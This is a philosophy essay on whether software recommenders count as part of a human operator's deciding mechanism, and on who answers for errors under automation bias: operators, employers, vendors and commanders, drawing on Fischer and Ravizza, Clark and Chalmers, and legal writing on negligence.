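Suppose a doctor still signs every prescription but has stopped assessing patients herself, so the risk score determines who gets the painkiller. One could argue that the score has become part of how she decides and is no longer advice to her. If so, Fischer and Ravizza's test should apply to the doctor and the software together, and it matters less whether she alone is receptive to reasons.

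The argument for this view, the inclusion argument, runs as follows:

1. Whatever settles a decision belongs to the mechanism that produces it.
2. When an operator defers as a matter of course, the recommendation settles the decision.
3. So when an operator defers as a matter of course, the recommender belongs to the mechanism.

### Testing the first premise

Fischer and Ravizza's notion of a mechanism seems to support the first premise. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (Ovenden 2018) describes a mechanism as the process that leads to the action, and a process can include things outside the person. If you toss a coin to choose between two flats, the toss is part of the process that leads you to sign the lease.

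But the premise is false as it stands, because reasons also settle decisions. When an attentive pharmacist rejects a dose because the patient is four, the child's age settles her decision, but her deciding mechanism responds to the age and does not include it.

A natural repair is to count as part of the mechanism only what turns the facts of the case into a decision. The child's age doesn't do that, but the attentive pharmacist's judgment does. If a colleague approves every recommendation without reading it, the software's calculation does it for him. The repaired premise also distinguishes the software from the coin, whose chance of landing heads doesn't depend on what the flats are like. Even if the coin still counts as a step in the process, it doesn't make the process more responsive to reasons.

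A trusted human adviser is a harder case. Suppose Ruth, a retired teacher, sells shares whenever her accountant, Karl, tells her to, and never looks at the figures. Karl turns the facts about her finances into her decision to sell, so under the repaired premise he is part of her deciding mechanism. Most people would instead say that Ruth decided, on Karl's advice, to sell. Clark and Chalmers (1998), however, argue in *The extended mind* that a person's mind can include things outside the body, and suggest that a secretary or accountant might hold some of a person's beliefs, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility.

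Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (2024), point out a problem with counting other people as part of someone's mind. If it is wrong to alter part of someone's mind without their consent, and Karl is part of Ruth's mind, then Karl needs Ruth's consent to change his own opinion of her shares.

One way to keep Karl out of Ruth's deciding mechanism is to say that he is an agent too. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, adopt this kind of distinction from Hernández-Orallo and Vold. A collective agent consists of autonomous parties, while an extended agent is one person together with a non-autonomous device. Ruth and Karl would then be two agents, while a pharmacist and her software might be one, though software that also acts on its own might be closer to Karl. But Karl and a piece of accounting software could contribute exactly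 the same thing to Ruth's decision. If only one of them belongs to her mechanism, the reason can't be that it settles the decision, so the inclusion argument needs a further criterion.

Philosophers have offered several candidates, and three cases can help test them. In the first, a pilot shuts down an engine because of a false fire warning, as pilots did in Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' simulator. In the second, which comes from Telakivi and colleagues, a taxi driver always has her navigation app on and doesn't question it while everything seems to be going well. She learned the city through the app and could hardly find her way without it. In the third, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial weighs a computed risk score alongside the charge, the defendant's record and the lawyers' arguments.

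### When contrary reasons make no difference

On the simplest criterion, the recommender belongs to the mechanism if nothing else about the case affects what the operator does once she knows the recommendation. Statisticians would say that the recommendation "screens off" the other facts from the decision:

P(D | R, F) = P(D | R)

Here D is the decision, R is the recommendation, and F is any other fact available to the operator.

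The judge's risk score fails this test. Suppose she detains 80% of high-scoring defendants who have missed court dates before, and 30% of high-scoring defendants who haven't. The score is the same in both groups, so something else must be affecting her decisions.

The driver's app meets the criterion on ordinary trips, because she follows its instructions to turn left whatever the street signs say. But she wouldn't follow them into a river, so the criterion has to allow some exceptions, and it is unclear how many.

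The pilot is hard to classify because every pilot in the simulator faced the same facts. The experiment can't show whether they would have acted differently if, for example, a gauge had plainly shown a cool engine. Repeated trials help only if there are many. A student in Skitka's study who followed all six of the aid's wrong instructions might still reject up to 46% of such instructions over a long series (the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval).

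This criterion measures something important, namely whether the operator's own reading of the case contributes to the decision, but it doesn't show where the mechanism ends. A clerk might carry out every order from his manager without thinking, so that the orders screen off everything else. That doesn't make the manager part of the clerk's mechanism, because we could equally call the mechanism obedience and the order its input. Two descriptions of a pharmacist who approves every dose unread likewise predict the same approvals. Her mechanism might be accepting what the software recommends, with the software outside it, or calculating and approving doses, with the software inside it.

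### Clark and Chalmers's conditions

Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. His counterpart Inga recalls the address from memory. Otto's notebook plays the same role as Inga's memory, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They rely on the general principle that if a process would count as thinking if it happened in the head, it also counts as thinking when it happens outside the head.

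They list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. The information is directly available without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers consider the first three crucial and the fourth arguable, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs without ever consciously endorsing them, for example through subliminal perception.

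The driver's app has the first three features. The judge's risk score lacks the third, because she weighs the score instead of endorsing it automatically. The pilots' fire warning is always available, and they acted on it at once, but their questionnaire answers show that they didn't endorse it on reflection. Fire warnings are also rare, and Clark and Chalmers say they would be much less likely to credit Otto with a standing belief if he had consulted a guidebook only once.

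The condition that a person must have endorsed the information in the past matters more for recommenders than for notebooks. Otto's notebook stores conclusions he has already accepted, while dosing software produces conclusions the pharmacist has never considered. If past endorsement is necessary for belief, such software can't contain her beliefs. If it isn't, she seems to believe the dose the software would display for every patient in the hospital before she sees it. Clark and Chalmers similarly ask whether a reader believes the contents of a page before reading it, and decline to give a categorical answer.

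Someone who counts the software as part of the deciding mechanism might reply that it extends the pharmacist's reasoning, not her stock of beliefs. Clark and Chalmers's example of extended reasoning is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. This rotation takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, compared with about 1,000 to rotate the shape mentally. But the player is asking a question and judges the answer by eye, while a pharmacist who approves doses without reading them does neither.

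Automatic endorsement is a strange requirement for counting software as part of a person's mind, because it closely resembles automation bias. If it is necessary, the software stops being part of a pharmacist's mind when she starts checking its recommendations, and can become part of it again only if she stops. *AI as IA* (2025) discusses a man called Theodore who always has a moral AI adviser with him and accepts its advice without hesitation. If the adviser counts as an extension of his mind, its ethical reasoning is arguably his too, but he would then get credit for more moral reasoning the less he thought for himself. *AI as IA* suggests that a stronger defence of such advisers may be that many ways of using them would enrich a person's own reasoning instead of replacing it.

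Some philosophers have proposed a further condition, that the user be able to scrutinise and correct the resource when necessary. This would favour counting the software as part of the deciding mechanism if the pharmacist could correct it and leaving it out if they couldn't, however much they deferred to it.

### Influence in both directions

Biologists face a similar question about which parts of an organism belong to the mechanism for a particular behaviour. Carl Craver published an answer in 2007, called mutual manipulability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) explains that a part belongs to the mechanism if it lies within the whole, changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour changes the part. A standard example is a mouse finding its way through a water maze. Interfering with its hippocampus, a brain region involved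 in memory, changes how it navigates, and setting it to navigate changes the activity there.

David Kaplan applied this criterion to extended minds in 2012. According to Krickel's *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* (2020), one attraction is that it requires no agreed definition of thinking. It also doesn't count the objects people perceive as parts of their minds, because changing an object changes a person's perception of it, but changing the perception, for example by interfering with the visual cortex, doesn't change the object.

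The fire warning, like a perceived object, affects the pilot's deliberation, but nothing in that deliberation switches it on or off. The same is true of the risk score if the software calculated it from the court file before the hearing. But the app's instructions change the driver's route, and when she misses a turn, the app changes its instructions. *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* treats mutual manipulability as an instance of continuous reciprocal causation, in which each side keeps affecting the other, as the driver and her app do.

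This result is awkward for the inclusion argument, because deferring to a chatbot is not influence in both directions. A doctor who raises objections, adds findings and gets the chatbot to revise its diagnosis both influences it and is influenced by it, while a doctor who simply obeys its first answer is only influenced. On this criterion, there is a stronger case for counting the chatbot as part of the sceptical doctor's deciding mechanism than as part of the obedient doctor's.

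The result also depends on which behaviour is being explained. Krickel refines the criterion by requiring that an earlier phase of the behaviour affect the component and that the component affect a later phase. The pharmacist's review of an order begins when the dose appears on her screen. The software has finished its calculation by then, so no phase of her review affects it, and it falls outside the mechanism for that review. But it is part of the mechanism for the hospital's whole process of setting a dose, because the nurse's typing affects the calculation and the calculation affects the approval. The review seems the better behaviour to explain if the question is whether the pharmacist controlled her approval. However, that choice comes from an interest in her responsibility and couldn't be settled by examining the software more closely.

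Philosophers of science also disagree about the criterion. Critics argue that the experiment it requires is impossible, because nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts. Piccinini, in *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, replies that scientists routinely do such experiments by changing the input to the whole and observing what happens to the part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a newer proposal, which defines a component as whatever lies causally between a mechanism's input and its output. By this definition, the fire warning would be a component of the process that runs from the engine's sensors to the shutdown.

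Mutual manipulability may also include too much. Krickel gives the example of someone copying a pattern of coloured blocks. The person's arm movements and the copying affect each other, yet nobody concludes that thinking extends into the arms. By the same reasoning, the taxi's steering wheel would count as part of the deciding mechanism along with the app. Krickel therefore also requires, roughly, that the component not be specific to one behaviour. The app's route calculation might meet this requirement, since the driver could also use the route to quote a fare or direct a colleague.

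### Devices that enable and devices that suppress

Telakivi and colleagues imagine people who use AI devices. Riku has trouble reading other people's emotions, so he often fails to notice that he has upset someone. A smart helmet that detects emotion in faces and voices lets him take people's feelings into account. Reko uses an AI assistant to plan his days and gradually loses control of his choices. Telakivi and colleagues find it natural to say that Riku and his helmet together form a moral agent. They find it natural to describe Reko, however, as an agent whom the technology prevents from exercising his agency, so his assistant seems not to be part of the agent.

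Telakivi and colleagues defend this asymmetry by separating what a person's thinking consists of from what the agent consists of. The helmet and the assistant may contribute to their users' thinking in similar ways. But to identify the agent, they start from the capacities that something must have to be a moral agent, and they count those capacities as belonging to the agent. The helmet helps provide such a capacity, while the assistant undermines one.

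This criterion looks circular when applied to responsibility. To find out whether the pharmacist's approval came from a receptive mechanism, we have to know what the mechanism includes, but the criterion includes the software only if it helps to make her receptive. A device that made someone less receptive could then never count against a mechanism, because it would never be part of one.

The circularity can be avoided, because an experimenter can test whether a device enables agency without first deciding whether the device is part of the agent. She could count how often Riku notices that he has upset someone, with and without the helmet. She would then know what he can respond to when he wears it. Calling the helmet part of him would add nothing to that knowledge, so the boundary can't serve as independent evidence that he is responsible.

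A more practical difficulty is that the same device can both enable and suppress an operator's response to reasons. In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, the alert system made students less likely to prescribe a dangerous medicine when it flagged the medicine, but more likely to when it didn't. Judged one order at a time, the system would be part of the student's deciding mechanism when it was right and outside it when it was wrong. Over many orders, at the experiment's error rates, the system would reduce these prescribing errors unless it missed more than about 54% of the dangerous medicines.

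The false alarm falls outside the deciding mechanism because it suppressed the pilot's agency, although a true alarm from the same panel might fall inside. The driver's app falls inside because it enables her to find her way, though Telakivi and colleagues warn that her own skills will decline if she never navigates without it. The judge's score, if accurate, also seems to fall inside because it lets her respond to a risk she might otherwise miss. But a truthful witness does the same for her without becoming part of her. The criterion therefore needs to distinguish giving someone a capacity from giving them information.

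| Criterion | Pilot and false alarm | Driver and navigation app | Judge and risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else affects the decision | Unclear | Yes, on ordinary trips | No |
| Constant, easily available and automatically endorsed | Partly | Yes | No |
| Influence in both directions | No | Yes | No |
| Enables agency | No | Yes | Yes, if accurate |

The driver's app is the strongest candidate for being part of the deciding mechanism, because the driver has a long habit of using it and interacts with it constantly. The pilot's alarm is a weak candidate, even though obeying a false alarm is a textbook commission error. A commission error requires neither long habit nor constant interaction, and it is usually more natural to describe one as a bad decision the operator made based on bad advice.

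### Deciding what comes up for decision

Omission errors are different because the operator has no recommendation to accept. If the software fails to flag an allergy, the pharmacist may never think about whether the patient has one.

The case for counting a recommender as part of the deciding mechanism may be stronger when it determines which questions the operator considers than when she accepts its advice. An operator who accepts bad advice could still have answered the question herself. When the software determines what she considers, it does a job that her own attention would otherwise do. If a process in her brain selected which details of a chart deserved thought, it would count as part of her thinking, so by Clark and Chalmers's principle the software's selection should count too.

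Clowes and colleagues discuss AI devices that anticipate what information their users will need and present it unasked. With such a device, Otto wouldn't have to open his notebook. But they worry that it could undermine a person's autonomy. For example, if someone goes on a diet, the device could keep showing them takeaway offers based on their past behaviour.

In Skitka's study, students with the monitoring aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without it. Many of those with the aid had apparently stopped looking for events themselves, which suggests that operators do hand over this kind of work.

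Omission errors are ambiguous evidence that the software has become part of the operator's deciding mechanism, though. A specialist who misses a cancer that the mammogram software didn't mark may be searching less of the image or, as Alberdi and colleagues also suggested, treating the missing mark as evidence of health. In the first case the software has taken over part of her search, but in the second she is still searching and weighing the evidence herself, and the software is no more part of her mechanism than the risk score is part of the judge's. Tracking her eyes could help to distinguish the two. If she examined the tumour and dismissed it, she probably took the missing mark as evidence. If she never looked there, but would have with the software off, she was relying on the software for that part of the search.

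A person can depend completely on a source without the source becoming part of the mechanism by which she decides. Someone who pays bills as they arrive will fail to pay one that the post office loses, but the post office is not part of how she decides to pay.

It also matters whether the operator decides anything. When the pharmacist approves an order with an unflagged allergy, she makes a decision, and the software's allergy check replaces one step of it. But if fraud software screens 10,000 benefit claims and passes 50 to an investigator, it clears the other 9,950 without any decision from her. The software is hardly part of her deciding mechanism for those claims, because she has none. So a recommender with more control over which cases the operator sees is more plausibly part of some deciding mechanism, but at the extreme that mechanism is no longer the operator's.

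### What depends on the boundary

Suppose one of these criteria, or a better one, does include the recommender in the deciding mechanism. How this affects a verdict about receptivity depends on how the operator compares with the operator and machine as a pair. In the table below, an operator is receptive if she would recognise contrary reasons herself with the recommendation in front of her. The pair is receptive if the decisions they produce together respond to such reasons.

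| | Pair receptive | Pair not receptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator receptive** | A pharmacist notices that the weight doesn't fit the age and corrects the dose. | An investigator judges well every claim she sees, but the software withholds most of the fraudulent ones. |
| **Operator not receptive** | A pharmacist approves every dose unread, but the software reliably checks weight, age and allergies. | A pharmacist approves every dose unread, and the software never compares weight with age. |

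Whether the software counts as part of the deciding mechanism matters only when the operator alone and the operator with the software respond differently to reasons, as in the investigator's case. If the software is part of her mechanism, that mechanism misses most fraud, however good her own judgment is. If it is outside, her mechanism is sound but receives a poor selection of claims.

The boundary of the mechanism also matters for the pharmacist who approves doses unread but has reliable software. If the software is part of her mechanism, her approvals seem to come from a mechanism that is receptive to reasons, and she may have guidance control over them. She doesn't if the software is outside it. Her patients are equally safe either way. The arrangement also does well on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which applies to the whole system and not to her alone.

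But receptivity is a capacity to recognise reasons, including moral ones, and it isn't clear that either the pharmacist or the software recognises any here. The software lowers the dose for a four-year-old because it applies a rule, and the pharmacist never notices that the patient is a child. The engineers who wrote the rule presumably recognised that overdoses harm children, but they did so long before this order and aren't part of the pair. One could reply that recognising reasons just means reliably producing the right dose for the medical facts, but then the software would be receptive even without the pharmacist.

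Riku and his helmet are a better example of a receptive pair. The helmet detects that someone is upset, and Riku understands why that matters. He could also see that an actor crying in a rehearsal doesn't need an apology. Riku recognises the reason with the helmet's help, whereas the pharmacist only gives her approval.

A pair that depends entirely on its software can also have a good record and still be fragile. Suppose the software catches 95% of wrong doses and the pharmacist catches none of the rest, so the pair catches 95%. If she read the charts and caught 60% of the errors the software missed, the pair would catch 98%. Both records are good, but they could diverge sharply when a new kind of reason arises. For example, a chart might include a handwritten note, which the software can't read, that another ward has already given the drug. A pharmacist who reads the charts might notice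 the note, but a pair whose pharmacist doesn't read them can't respond to it.

### The view that the boundary changes nothing

Some philosophers doubt that responsibility depends at all on whether a device is part of its user or only influences her. Telakivi and colleagues cite Clowes and colleagues for the view that the biggest open questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation are the same in both cases. Clowes and colleagues themselves claim only that some ethical concerns are the same, and they give an example in which responsibility seems to depend on the difference.

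In one example, a recruitment consultant called Janet relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate between candidates. Attention seems to fall on the system's developer if the system is only a tool. But if it is part of Janet's mind, then her own mind produced the biased decisions, and people are usually responsible for what their minds produce.

On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, this conclusion doesn't follow. An irresistible compulsion also comes from a person's own mind, but it doesn't make the person responsible. If the hiring system is part of Janet's mechanism, that mechanism may be unable to recognise the merits of the candidates it discriminates against, which could excuse her. If the system is only a tool, she could still be to blame, because she may have known about the bias or neglected an easy check. Either way, one has to ask what she knew, what she could have found out,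 and what the developer told her.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) defends a similar view of organisations. It compares AI systems to the "muscles, sinews and ligaments" of a bureaucracy. They increase what the organisation can do, but responsibility stays entirely with its human members. This is a good reason to deny that software becomes responsible by becoming part of a mechanism, but it doesn't show how to divide responsibility between Janet, her employer and the developer.

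Ordinary judgments of responsibility may not depend on the boundary either. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that observers shift responsibility from an AI system to the human working with it because they see the system as lacking autonomy. They seem to infer this from the system's expected role in the team rather than from its mental abilities. But this way of assigning responsibility could be mistaken.

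The boundary does matter within Fischer and Ravizza's theory, because control there depends on whether "the" mechanism is receptive to reasons. For the pharmacist with reliable software, moving the boundary could turn an approval that she didn't control into one that she did, even though nothing in the pharmacy had changed. The criteria for drawing the boundary conflict, so they are a weak basis for deciding whether she had control. A less contentious approach is to specify which reasons would have changed the decision, and whether through the operator or the software. In this case, the child's age would have changed the dose through the software, and the note from the other ward would not have changed it at all.

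## Who answers for a decision made by deference

Suppose the pharmacist was not receptive to reasons when she approved the child's dose. Late in a long shift, she was approving orders in a way that left her unable to notice the child's age, although it was plainly on the screen. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, she lacked guidance control over the approval. She may still be responsible for it if she was responsible for losing that control.

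Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain tracing with the example of a drunk driver who causes a serious accident. At the moment of the crash, the driver is too impaired to meet the conditions for responsibility. But he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive and might cause an accident, and his responsibility traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged his tea instead, he would have made no such choice and would not be responsible.

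### Tracing reliance to an earlier choice

A pharmacist who decides at the start of her shift to approve whatever the software recommends is like the drunk driver. She knows that the software makes mistakes and that nobody else will catch them. She can't foresee this child or a weight entered in pounds, but the driver couldn't foresee whom he would hit either.

Most reliance probably develops gradually. A pharmacist might spend a minute on each order in her first week with the software, half a minute by spring and five seconds by autumn, without ever deciding to stop checking. One could trace her responsibility to the day she agreed to work with the software, but her job required it, much as if an employer required a driver to drink a little before every trip.

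She may also not know that her checking has declined. In a review of complacency in healthcare, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 trial in which nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance were associated with its misleading effect, though the clinicians denied in interviews that it had misled them. The review also describes complacency as partly "learned carelessness", from which experts are no better protected than amateurs. If clinicians don't notice the effect even when an interviewer asks, they are unlikely to notice it developing during ordinary work.

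The objection that a pharmacist can't feel her checks getting worse is weaker than it looks, because a drunk driver may also feel fit to drive. He is responsible because he knew what alcohol does before he started drinking. A pharmacist who has learned about automation bias can likewise foresee that her checks will get worse. While still alert, she could arrange to time herself or have a colleague review a sample of her approvals.

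But the driver could have avoided the risk entirely by not driving. The pharmacist's precautions are much less reliable. In Skitka's experiment, teaching people about both kinds of error reduced only one of them. Tracing therefore makes the pharmacist responsible for neglecting precautions she knew about, but it supports holding her responsible for the overdose only if those precautions would probably have prevented it.

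### Failing to check as negligence

Negligence compares what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances, so an operator can be negligent without having earlier chosen to stop checking. Jovchevski and colleagues apply this idea to weak automation bias, in which the operator never consults the contrary evidence. She intends no harm, but she ought to have known better, given the evidence available to her and the duties of her role.

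In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Coco (2023) examines how this works for war crimes. In one scenario, an armed drone misidentifies a civilian car as a military vehicle and requests permission to fire. The operator trusts the drone and gives permission. To convict the operator of intentionally attacking civilians, the International Criminal Court would have to find that the operator knew the target was civilian and intended to attack it. An operator who honestly believed the car was military had neither that knowledge nor that intent, even if the belief was unreasonable.

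Some courts have accepted recklessness for this crime, which means seeing a risk and taking it anyway. Coco points out that automation bias may rule out recklessness too, because it can keep the operator from seeing the risk. Negligence means failing to see a risk that one should have seen, so the same bias that defeats a charge of intent can be the basis for a charge of negligence. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider creating offences of negligence for people who use such weapons, or even of strict liability, which requires no fault. The sentences could be lower than for intentional crimes.

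Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed, and the pharmacist may have been unable to notice it at that moment. A finding of negligence therefore does not show that the operator had control. A court can still find her negligent, but under Fischer and Ravizza's theory she is not morally responsible unless her failure traces back to something she did control.

It is also hard to say how a reasonable operator behaves. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, requires a "gross deviation" from a reasonable person's care. But a medical student in Lyell and colleagues' experiment who prescribed the dangerous medicine that the system had not flagged did what most of her peers did. A court could reply that reasonable care is what people ought to do, even if most don't do it. Still, when most trained people fail at a task, whoever designed the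 task may be at fault.

### Owning a mechanism one cannot inspect

The criteria for what counts as part of the mechanism that decided the dose don't settle whether the software was included. If it was, the question becomes whether the pharmacist and the software together were receptive to reasons. Even if they were, she answers for the dose only if she also made the mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, although she can't inspect how the software works.

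People can own a decision even if they can't inspect the mechanism it depends on. Nobody can inspect the brain processes behind their own memory, yet people own decisions that depend on it. They also own decisions they make by tossing a coin.

However, the person tossing the coin knows the result is random, and people usually have some sense of when their memory is unreliable. Users of AI systems often lack this knowledge. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) compare AI with an MRI scanner. A radiologist can see when a patient stops holding their breath and knows the image will be inaccurate. An AI system can produce a wildly wrong output with high confidence, and nothing may warn the user to question it rather than rely on it.

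Ownership therefore seems to require a fair idea of what a mechanism responds to and when it fails, but not of its inner workings. Suppose the pharmacist wrongly believes that the software compares weight with age. She has accepted responsibility for a safer process than the one she is using. If the vendor misled her, it is hard to say that she owns the actual process. If she never asked, she may be to blame for not asking.

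An operator's attitude towards her approvals also matters. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports growing evidence that AI makes users feel less responsible for the consequences of their decisions. Fischer and Ravizza's condition requires agents to see that others may have moral reactions towards them because of what they do. That requirement alone would let an operator escape responsibility by ceasing to see this. The historical part of the condition prevents that for a pharmacist who took responsibility for her approvals years ago, but not for a trainee who has always worked with the software and never thought of the approvals as her own.

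If nobody owns the mechanism, there may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a system causes serious harm and nobody is responsible. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* explains that the argument for such gaps assumes the systems themselves can't be responsible. Its title implies that they can be. But the argument concerns systems with considerable autonomy, and software that multiplies a weight by a dose is a poor candidate for blame.

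### Value judgments that nobody at the counter made

An operator can understand a system's reliability well and still make decisions that don't reflect her values. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) distinguishes three questions about responsibility: who deserves blame or punishment (accountability), who can explain and justify the decision (answerability), and whose values the decision expresses (attributability).

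Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter who uses an AI system to rank applicants. When she reads applications herself, she looks for diversity, team spirit and a good work ethic, but is wary of workaholics. The system also weighs such qualities against each other, but she can't see exactly how. If she follows its ranking, the decision partly expresses values she has never endorsed. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. The gap exists even if the system's weighting happens to match her values, because she doesn't know that it does.

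Sometimes no individual made the relevant value judgment. Zeiser describes software that predicts which treatment doctors would choose for a breast cancer patient and presents the prediction as a recommendation. The software turns a judgment about what is best for the patient into a statistical summary of doctors' past choices. The summary could reflect a balance between survival and side effects that none of those doctors would have chosen.

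Zeiser suggests showing users the values built into a system so that they can endorse them, or letting users adjust them. Limiting the system to factual information helps less than one might expect, because even a program that only reports whether a mole may be cancerous depends on its developers' choices about what to count as a case and whose images to collect.

An attributability gap is not always a problem. A benefits officer who applies her own values instead of the legislature's may be doing her job badly. Zeiser accepts that how much a gap matters depends on how much the task calls for individual judgment. Zeiser also accepts that people have to outsource some value judgments, for example when they rely on scientific studies. But a gap doesn't excuse carelessness. Someone who can't justify a decision because she relied on an opaque system may deserve blame for relying on it.

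Using a system may change Susan's own values, which Zeiser assumes stay the same. Buijsman and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, using an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. Users tended to write posts that agreed with the assistant, and to express the same opinion when asked afterwards. Only 10% noticed its bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it didn't.

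Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in someone's values is authentically their own only if they could become aware of it. They suggest that many small, unnoticed changes could eventually replace a professional's values. This would make tracing seriously difficult, because a doctor who had slowly adopted the attitude to pain relief reflected in a system's recommendations would have made no choice to which that attitude could be traced. But the long-term effect is still a hypothesis, and opinions about social media are probably easier to shift than a doctor's professional commitments.

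They are more concerned about people losing control over their decisions and values than about people losing independence in other ways. A programmer who can no longer write code alone but produces better code with AI, for example, may have lost little that matters.

### Autonomy and the duty to judge

Jovchevski and colleagues make a related argument that strong automation bias can compromise an operator's autonomy. An operator shows this bias when she follows a recommendation despite having attended to evidence against it.

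In one example from Jovchevski and colleagues, software classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist notices that it has irregular edges and that the patient has smoked heavily, and he knows both are warning signs. He judges that the nodule is probably not benign but discharges the patient because he thinks the software is more authoritative. They conclude that he isn't governing himself, because his action conflicts with his belief.

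They acknowledge that this argument doesn't apply to someone who is unsure of her own judgment and trusts the software more, because deferring then fits her beliefs. It may not apply to many confident operators either. If the radiologist thinks the software is the better judge, he may end up believing that the nodule is benign. Deferring conflicts with his beliefs only if he still thinks it isn't benign when he sends the patient home.

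Jovchevski and colleagues base their argument about unsure operators on the failure to adjust trust after repeated errors. They acknowledge that this argument requires a pattern of errors, so it can't show that any single decision lacked autonomy.

The remaining argument about autonomy is that operators may eventually stop regarding themselves as people with the authority to decide. Employers may treat the software's output as the standard and demand extensive justification from anyone who departs from it, and operators who rarely use their own judgment lose skill and confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this their strongest argument, but it depends on theories of autonomy that require certain attitudes towards oneself. They also conclude only that deference "may indicate" such a workplace, and a confident operator in a good hospital could show strong automation bias too.

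Jovchevski and colleagues begin their argument about duty with the objection that autonomous weapons can't appreciate the value of the lives they take. People therefore want a human in the process who will exercise moral judgment. An operator who defers to the system despite contrary evidence holds that position without exercising that judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues consider her error morally more troubling than the same error by a machine to which people had openly delegated the decision. One possible reason is that everyone else believes a person has considered the case.

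They limit this argument to high-stakes decisions and accept that an operator may still follow the recommendation after critical reflection. The argument also partly applies to operators who never look at the evidence.

The two arguments have opposite effects on blame. If deference has compromised the operator's autonomy, that seems a reason to blame her less. But blaming her for failing in a duty to exercise judgment assumes she could have exercised it. Both arguments could hold if her autonomy was reduced but not lost, or if the duty applied earlier, when she could still have protected her ability to judge.

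### Checking beforehand

Jeroen van den Hoven has proposed an earlier duty of this kind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with aircraft systems that steer planes away from collisions. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default, though they can override it. Before flying, a pilot is supposed to check, or have someone else check, whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and is later locked into a system that prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missing check.

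The pharmacist could ask before her first shift whether the software compares weight with age, how many orders she will have to handle and what happens if she rejects one. A duty to ask is easier to justify than expecting her to notice every error at three in the morning, because it applies when she is alert and has time to think. If she doesn't ask, responsibility for a later error can also be traced to that specific omission, even if her reliance on the software develops gradually.

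A pharmacist can't check everything herself, just as a pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers must make sure users can inquire about a system without undue difficulty. If the pharmacist asks whether the software checks the patient's age and the vendor wrongly tells her that it does, responsibility for her mistake moves to the vendor.

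### When responsibility moves to employers and designers

Employers often control whether an operator can check a recommendation. If a competent check takes two minutes and the hospital sends the pharmacist 60 orders an hour, she can check at most 30. The hospital has in effect decided that at least half of the orders will go unchecked, even if its policy requires her to check them all. The same reasoning would apply to commanders who gave analysts only seconds per target, as the disputed reports about Lavender allege.

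Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a case that supports moving responsibility from the person who makes a choice to the person who forced it. A captain tells Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will die. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the dilemma. A hospital creates a milder dilemma when it makes a pharmacist either skip dose checks or leave patients in pain for hours. The pharmacist may still share responsibility if she could have reported the problem safely and didn't.

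Janhonen and colleagues add that vendors may sell a system as decision support while pressure to be productive leads clinicians to let it decide. They argue that, whatever the vendor calls it, a system replaces the clinician's decision if nobody could assess its recommendation in a reasonable time.

Employers also decide the consequences of disagreeing. Sanctions discourage it, and so can paperwork if operators have to justify only the recommendations they reject. Coco mentions a rule that would require operators to explain why they approved a target or chose not to veto it, which would make agreeing take effort too. Such a rule would do little good at 60 orders an hour, since people would probably paste in the same explanation each time.

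Moving responsibility upwards is harder in criminal law. On the orthodox view, commanders are responsible for failing to prevent crimes that their subordinates commit. If automation bias means that an operator lacked the required intent, the operator may have committed no crime, and the case against the commander then fails too. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) discusses adapting command responsibility and the rules on accomplices to such cases. Coco reports another proposal, which would count the prohibited act as a crime for command responsibility even if nobody was culpable for it. As of 2023, courts had not adopted it.

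### The view that whoever signs must answer

Someone could reject most of this analysis and hold that a professional who signs a decision answers for it, regardless of her psychology. When she signs, she tells patients and colleagues that a qualified person has judged the dose safe, and they rely on that. If automation bias excused her, the least attentive professionals would have the best excuse. Holding the signer responsible would also be an easy rule to apply, because nobody would have to reconstruct what she noticed.

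A person can accept this kind of responsibility in advance for whatever a system does. Zeiser cites a proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens called "blank check responsibility", and suggests that it could be enough where people mainly need someone to bear blame and liability. Managers already take responsibility this way when they accept the blame for an employee's mistaken decision.

This view is much more convincing about answerability than about whether the pharmacist deserves punishment. She should tell the child's parents what happened, cooperate with the investigation and help to prevent another overdose, whether or not she had guidance control. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that assigning legal responsibility to people who lack the relevant control can be unfair and hard to enforce. Doing so could also let a hospital keep an impossible workload and employ someone to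 take the blame for the results.

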